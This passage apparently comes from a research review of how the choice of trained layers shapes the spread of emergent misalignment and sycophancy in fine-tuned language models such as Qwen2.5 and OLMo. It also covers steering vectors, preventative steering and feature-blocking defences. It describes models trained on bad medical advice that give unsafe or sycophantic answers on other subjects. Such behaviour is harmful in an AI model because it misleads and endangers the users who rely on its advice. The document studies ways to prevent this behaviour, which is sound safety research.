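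Training only the first three layers sometimes gave a slope at least as steep as training all layers. In OLMo, from medicine to extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 when only the first three layers were trained, 0.82 for all layers and 0.69 for the last three. In Qwen2.5-7B, from medicine to cybersecurity, it was about 0.77 for both the first three and all layers, and 0.60 for the last three.

A lower slope doesn't guarantee fewer unsafe answers, because α may differ too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared the rates themselves in 302 pairs of runs. Each pair had one run with early layers trained and one with late layers trained, with in-domain rates within two points of each other. Across all the pairs, training late layers lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training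 late layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of 376 comparisons. This is the best evidence that the choice of layers matters and that the late ones aren't simply learning less. However, about three quarters of the pairs come from Qwen2.5-14B, and many comparisons share a pair of runs, so they aren't independent.

The size of the effect also depends on what counts as unsafe. The main judge classified 25.4% of a large sample of answers as unsafe, while a stricter rubric from earlier work on emergent misalignment classified only 4.3% of them as misaligned. Much of the measured behaviour is therefore dangerous carelessness, such as telling a beginner to skip protective gear, rather than open malice. Early layers had a larger effect than late ones under either rubric. Across three judging methods, the slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63–0.79 for early layers and 0.37–0.55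 for late ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues also ran a test without a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages, scoring each answer by its overlap with a reference answer. The slope again fell as they trained deeper layers. This makes the main result more credible. It also makes training only late layers less useful as a safeguard, because doing so may also limit how far a wanted skill spreads.

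### Sycophancy and steering

Sycophancy did not follow the pattern. Its out-of-domain rate was about equal to its in-domain rate whether the first or the last three layers learned. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalizes so easily that the model treats the other subjects as if they were in-domain.

The form of the questions may be part of the reason. In both sycophantic training examples shown in the paper, a user gives a first name and then states a mistaken belief. All the sycophancy datasets come from the same source, so the questions about finance or sport may well have this form too. If so, the model could learn to agree whenever a question has this form, and changing the subject would hardly test generalization. By contrast, the unsafe-advice questions on other subjects came from a different source than the training questions.

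Steering a finished model did not reproduce the pattern either. Mukherjee and colleagues took vectors from a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad medical advice and added them to the original model, one layer at a time, at several strengths. Vectors in the middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, while vectors in the early and late layers often produced few. The slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth.

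This is a weak test of why training depends on depth, because steering at the early and late layers produced too few unsafe answers to measure a slope well. Steering with a constant vector also adds the same amount to a question about medicine as to one about cooking, whereas trained weights can respond to the difference. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives a more formal reason to expect steering and fine-tuning to differ. If a layer outputs x + F(x), fine-tuning changes only F, while steering after the layer acts on the whole sum, so the two can express different functions.

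The mismatch matters when choosing a layer for preventative steering. Riché and colleagues used layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B because a sweep had found steering most effective there. Such a sweep shows where a vector brings out a trait, but it may poorly predict how learning around that layer will generalize.

### What a constant can learn at each depth

The flatter slopes of late layers would be unsurprising if those layers could learn very little. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of changing a single layer: training all its weights, training a LoRA adapter, and adding one trained vector that is the same for every input. They first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths, science and coding. They then trained the chosen layer of the original model to imitate the teacher, keeping the rest of the model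 frozen.

Full training and LoRA worked at every depth tested. The constant vector worked well in the lower and middle layers but much less well near the output, in line with what Sinii and colleagues found for vectors in the last layer. Longer training did not noticeably close the gap. The gradients reaching low and high layers were of similar size, so weak gradients were not the cause.

Cai and colleagues then let the strength of the vector vary with the input:

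h′ = h + b · σ(a·h)

Here b is the direction, and σ(a·h) is a strength between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current activation. Adding this variable strength improved the results at all four late layers tested, while a version with the same number of trained values but a constant strength did not. In the late layers, the learned strengths were mostly close to 0 or 1, so the vector was effectively on for some tokens and off for others. In the lower and middle layers, the strengths were spread more evenly.

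Late layers can therefore learn these tasks, as long as the change can depend on the input. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise found that the last three layers can learn unsafe medical advice.

In image generators, a constant at the input can also do badly. Meral and colleagues report that constant vectors throughout the network recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while a single trained prompt token recovered 7–32% in models based on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The vectors had many more trained parameters than the token, so the two methods differed in more than where they were applied.

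Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, also trained only constants, adding one vector to each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. They rewarded the model for giving its own most common answer to each of 500 maths problems. Without further training, the vectors raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3% to 70.9%. These problems were similar to the training problems, so the result shows that constants can generalize within a domain, but not how well they generalize to other subjects.

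In a separate test, they trained a vector in one layer at a time. Results differed widely across nine layers, even though the vector had 3,584 trainable numbers in each. Layers where the vector received a larger gradient tended to reach higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the gradient's squared length, which they computed on 16 problems, and accuracy after training was 0.917.

This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' finding that layers with similar gradients performed very differently. The theory behind Vakada and colleagues' measure guarantees an improvement only for one small step. A layer with a large gradient can start learning quickly but may still be unable to express the full solution. The two groups also trained for different goals, one to imitate a teacher and the other to earn a reward.

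Transfer depends on more than depth. Cai and colleagues trained vectors on four sciences and compared their directions. Training on one science improved performance on another more when their vectors were better aligned, and alignment explained 91% of the variation across the six pairs. The figure is rough with so few pairs, but it suggests that two interventions could use the same layers and still generalize differently.

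### Why late layers might generalize less

One explanation is that the middle layers contain features for harmful behaviour in general. Training the early layers can activate these features, and the trait then appears on every subject. Training the last layers can't activate them, because those layers come after the middle ones, so the model has to learn the unsafe answers more directly. The strong effect of steering in the middle layers fits this idea. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also fits it. The paper identifies a small set of weights involved in narrow harmful behaviour and removes them before fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment, often even when the fine-tuning data came from a different harmful domain, so different harmful datasets seem to rely on some of the same weights.

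But Mukherjee and colleagues found that the slope declined gradually. If the shared features were confined to a few layers, it should drop sharply once the trained layers lie beyond them. The reading-comprehension result also needs an explanation that doesn't involve harmful features.

A more general possibility is that late layers receive a more detailed representation of the question, including its subject, and can tie what they learn to that subject. In the toy model from the start, with one weight for medical questions and another for requests for advice, more of the learning would then go into the medical weight. Early layers receive less of this detail, and many later layers process whatever they change. This explanation fits both the gradual decline and the reading-comprehension result, but nobody has tested it directly. One test would be to train the last layers on unsafe advice from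 many subjects at once. If they had been relying on the subject, the gap between early and late layers should shrink.

### The missing step between site and layer

These experiments all control which weights can change, whereas adding a prompt, a vector or an offset to the logits leaves every weight free to change. Grant and colleagues added their vector at layer 20 but trained adapters in every layer, as they did when they used prompts. Before attributing a difference between intervention sites to which layers learn, one would first have to show that the prompt, vector or offset shifts a substantial part of the learning from some layers to others.

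The gradients differ by site, as in the two-weight network, but we can't infer from this how much the weights will differ after thousands of steps, especially since AdamW rescales each weight's updates.

No one appears to have published measurements of how much each layer's weights change under preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Grant and colleagues measured gradients and activations, which showed that the layers up to where the steering vector was added learned to compensate for it, but not how much those layers changed relative to the layers above.

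Drake and Eberstadt made the closest measurement of weights, though they compared training methods instead of sites. In layers 49 to 53 of Qwen2.5-32B, they measured how much of the weight change pointed along a misalignment direction. For a LoRA adapter trained on insecure code, the share was 3.7 times what chance would give, compared with 1.7 times for secure code and about 1.4 times when they trained all the weights on either dataset. The concentration disappeared when they instead used a persona vector made by the standard recipe. Glass and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning changed weights 2.9 times as much along a direction they had edited as along random ones, though very little of this change reversed the edit. Applying either measure to every layer could show whether a prompt and a vector lead to different updates.

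Adding a prompt or vector during training may not greatly change where in the network learning happens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different harmful dataset. Three of the five most important attention heads were in the same positions in every copy, and restoring the original contributions of each copy's top five heads reduced misalignment more than restoring those of random heads. If training on different data affects the same heads, training with a different prompt or vector may too.

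However, when something blocks learning in one part of a network, the learning can happen elsewhere. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discourages training from strengthening a fixed set of internal features. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment returned in longer runs, apparently through other features or layers. A steering vector also changes which updates lower the loss, though it doesn't block features this way.

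Even if the site of an intervention changes which layers learn, the resulting effect on generalization may be modest. In Qwen2.5-14B, training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. An intervention that shifted only part of the learning to late layers would presumably lower it by less.

Preventative steering can have a much larger effect than that. In the independent test described earlier, adding an evil vector while training on bad medical advice lowered the in-domain rate from 51.7% to 29.7% and the rate on general questions from 19.8% to 0.2%. On the probit scale, these are falls of 0.58 and 2.03. A line through both runs would have a slope of about 3.5, three times the steepest slope quoted above. With insecure code, the general rate fell almost to zero while the in-domain rate hardly changed. These are single runs with a different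 judge, but they suggest that the vector has an effect that the usual training settings don't.

That doesn't have to involve moving the learning of the trait to later layers. If the early layers learn to produce the opposite of the vector on every input, they lower the trait on every subject, which would reduce α instead of the slope. The tendency of early-layer learning to spread would then be an advantage, because the suppression of the trait would spread.

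Freezing layers could test this. A trainer could add the vector at layer 20 in two runs, training only the layers up to layer 20 in one and only the layers above it in the other. Each run would also need an unsteered version for comparison. If the protection depends on early layers producing the opposite of the vector, it should largely disappear when those layers are frozen. Repeating the runs with a prompt instead of the vector, and then with an offset to the logits, would show whether the protection from those methods depends on the same layers.
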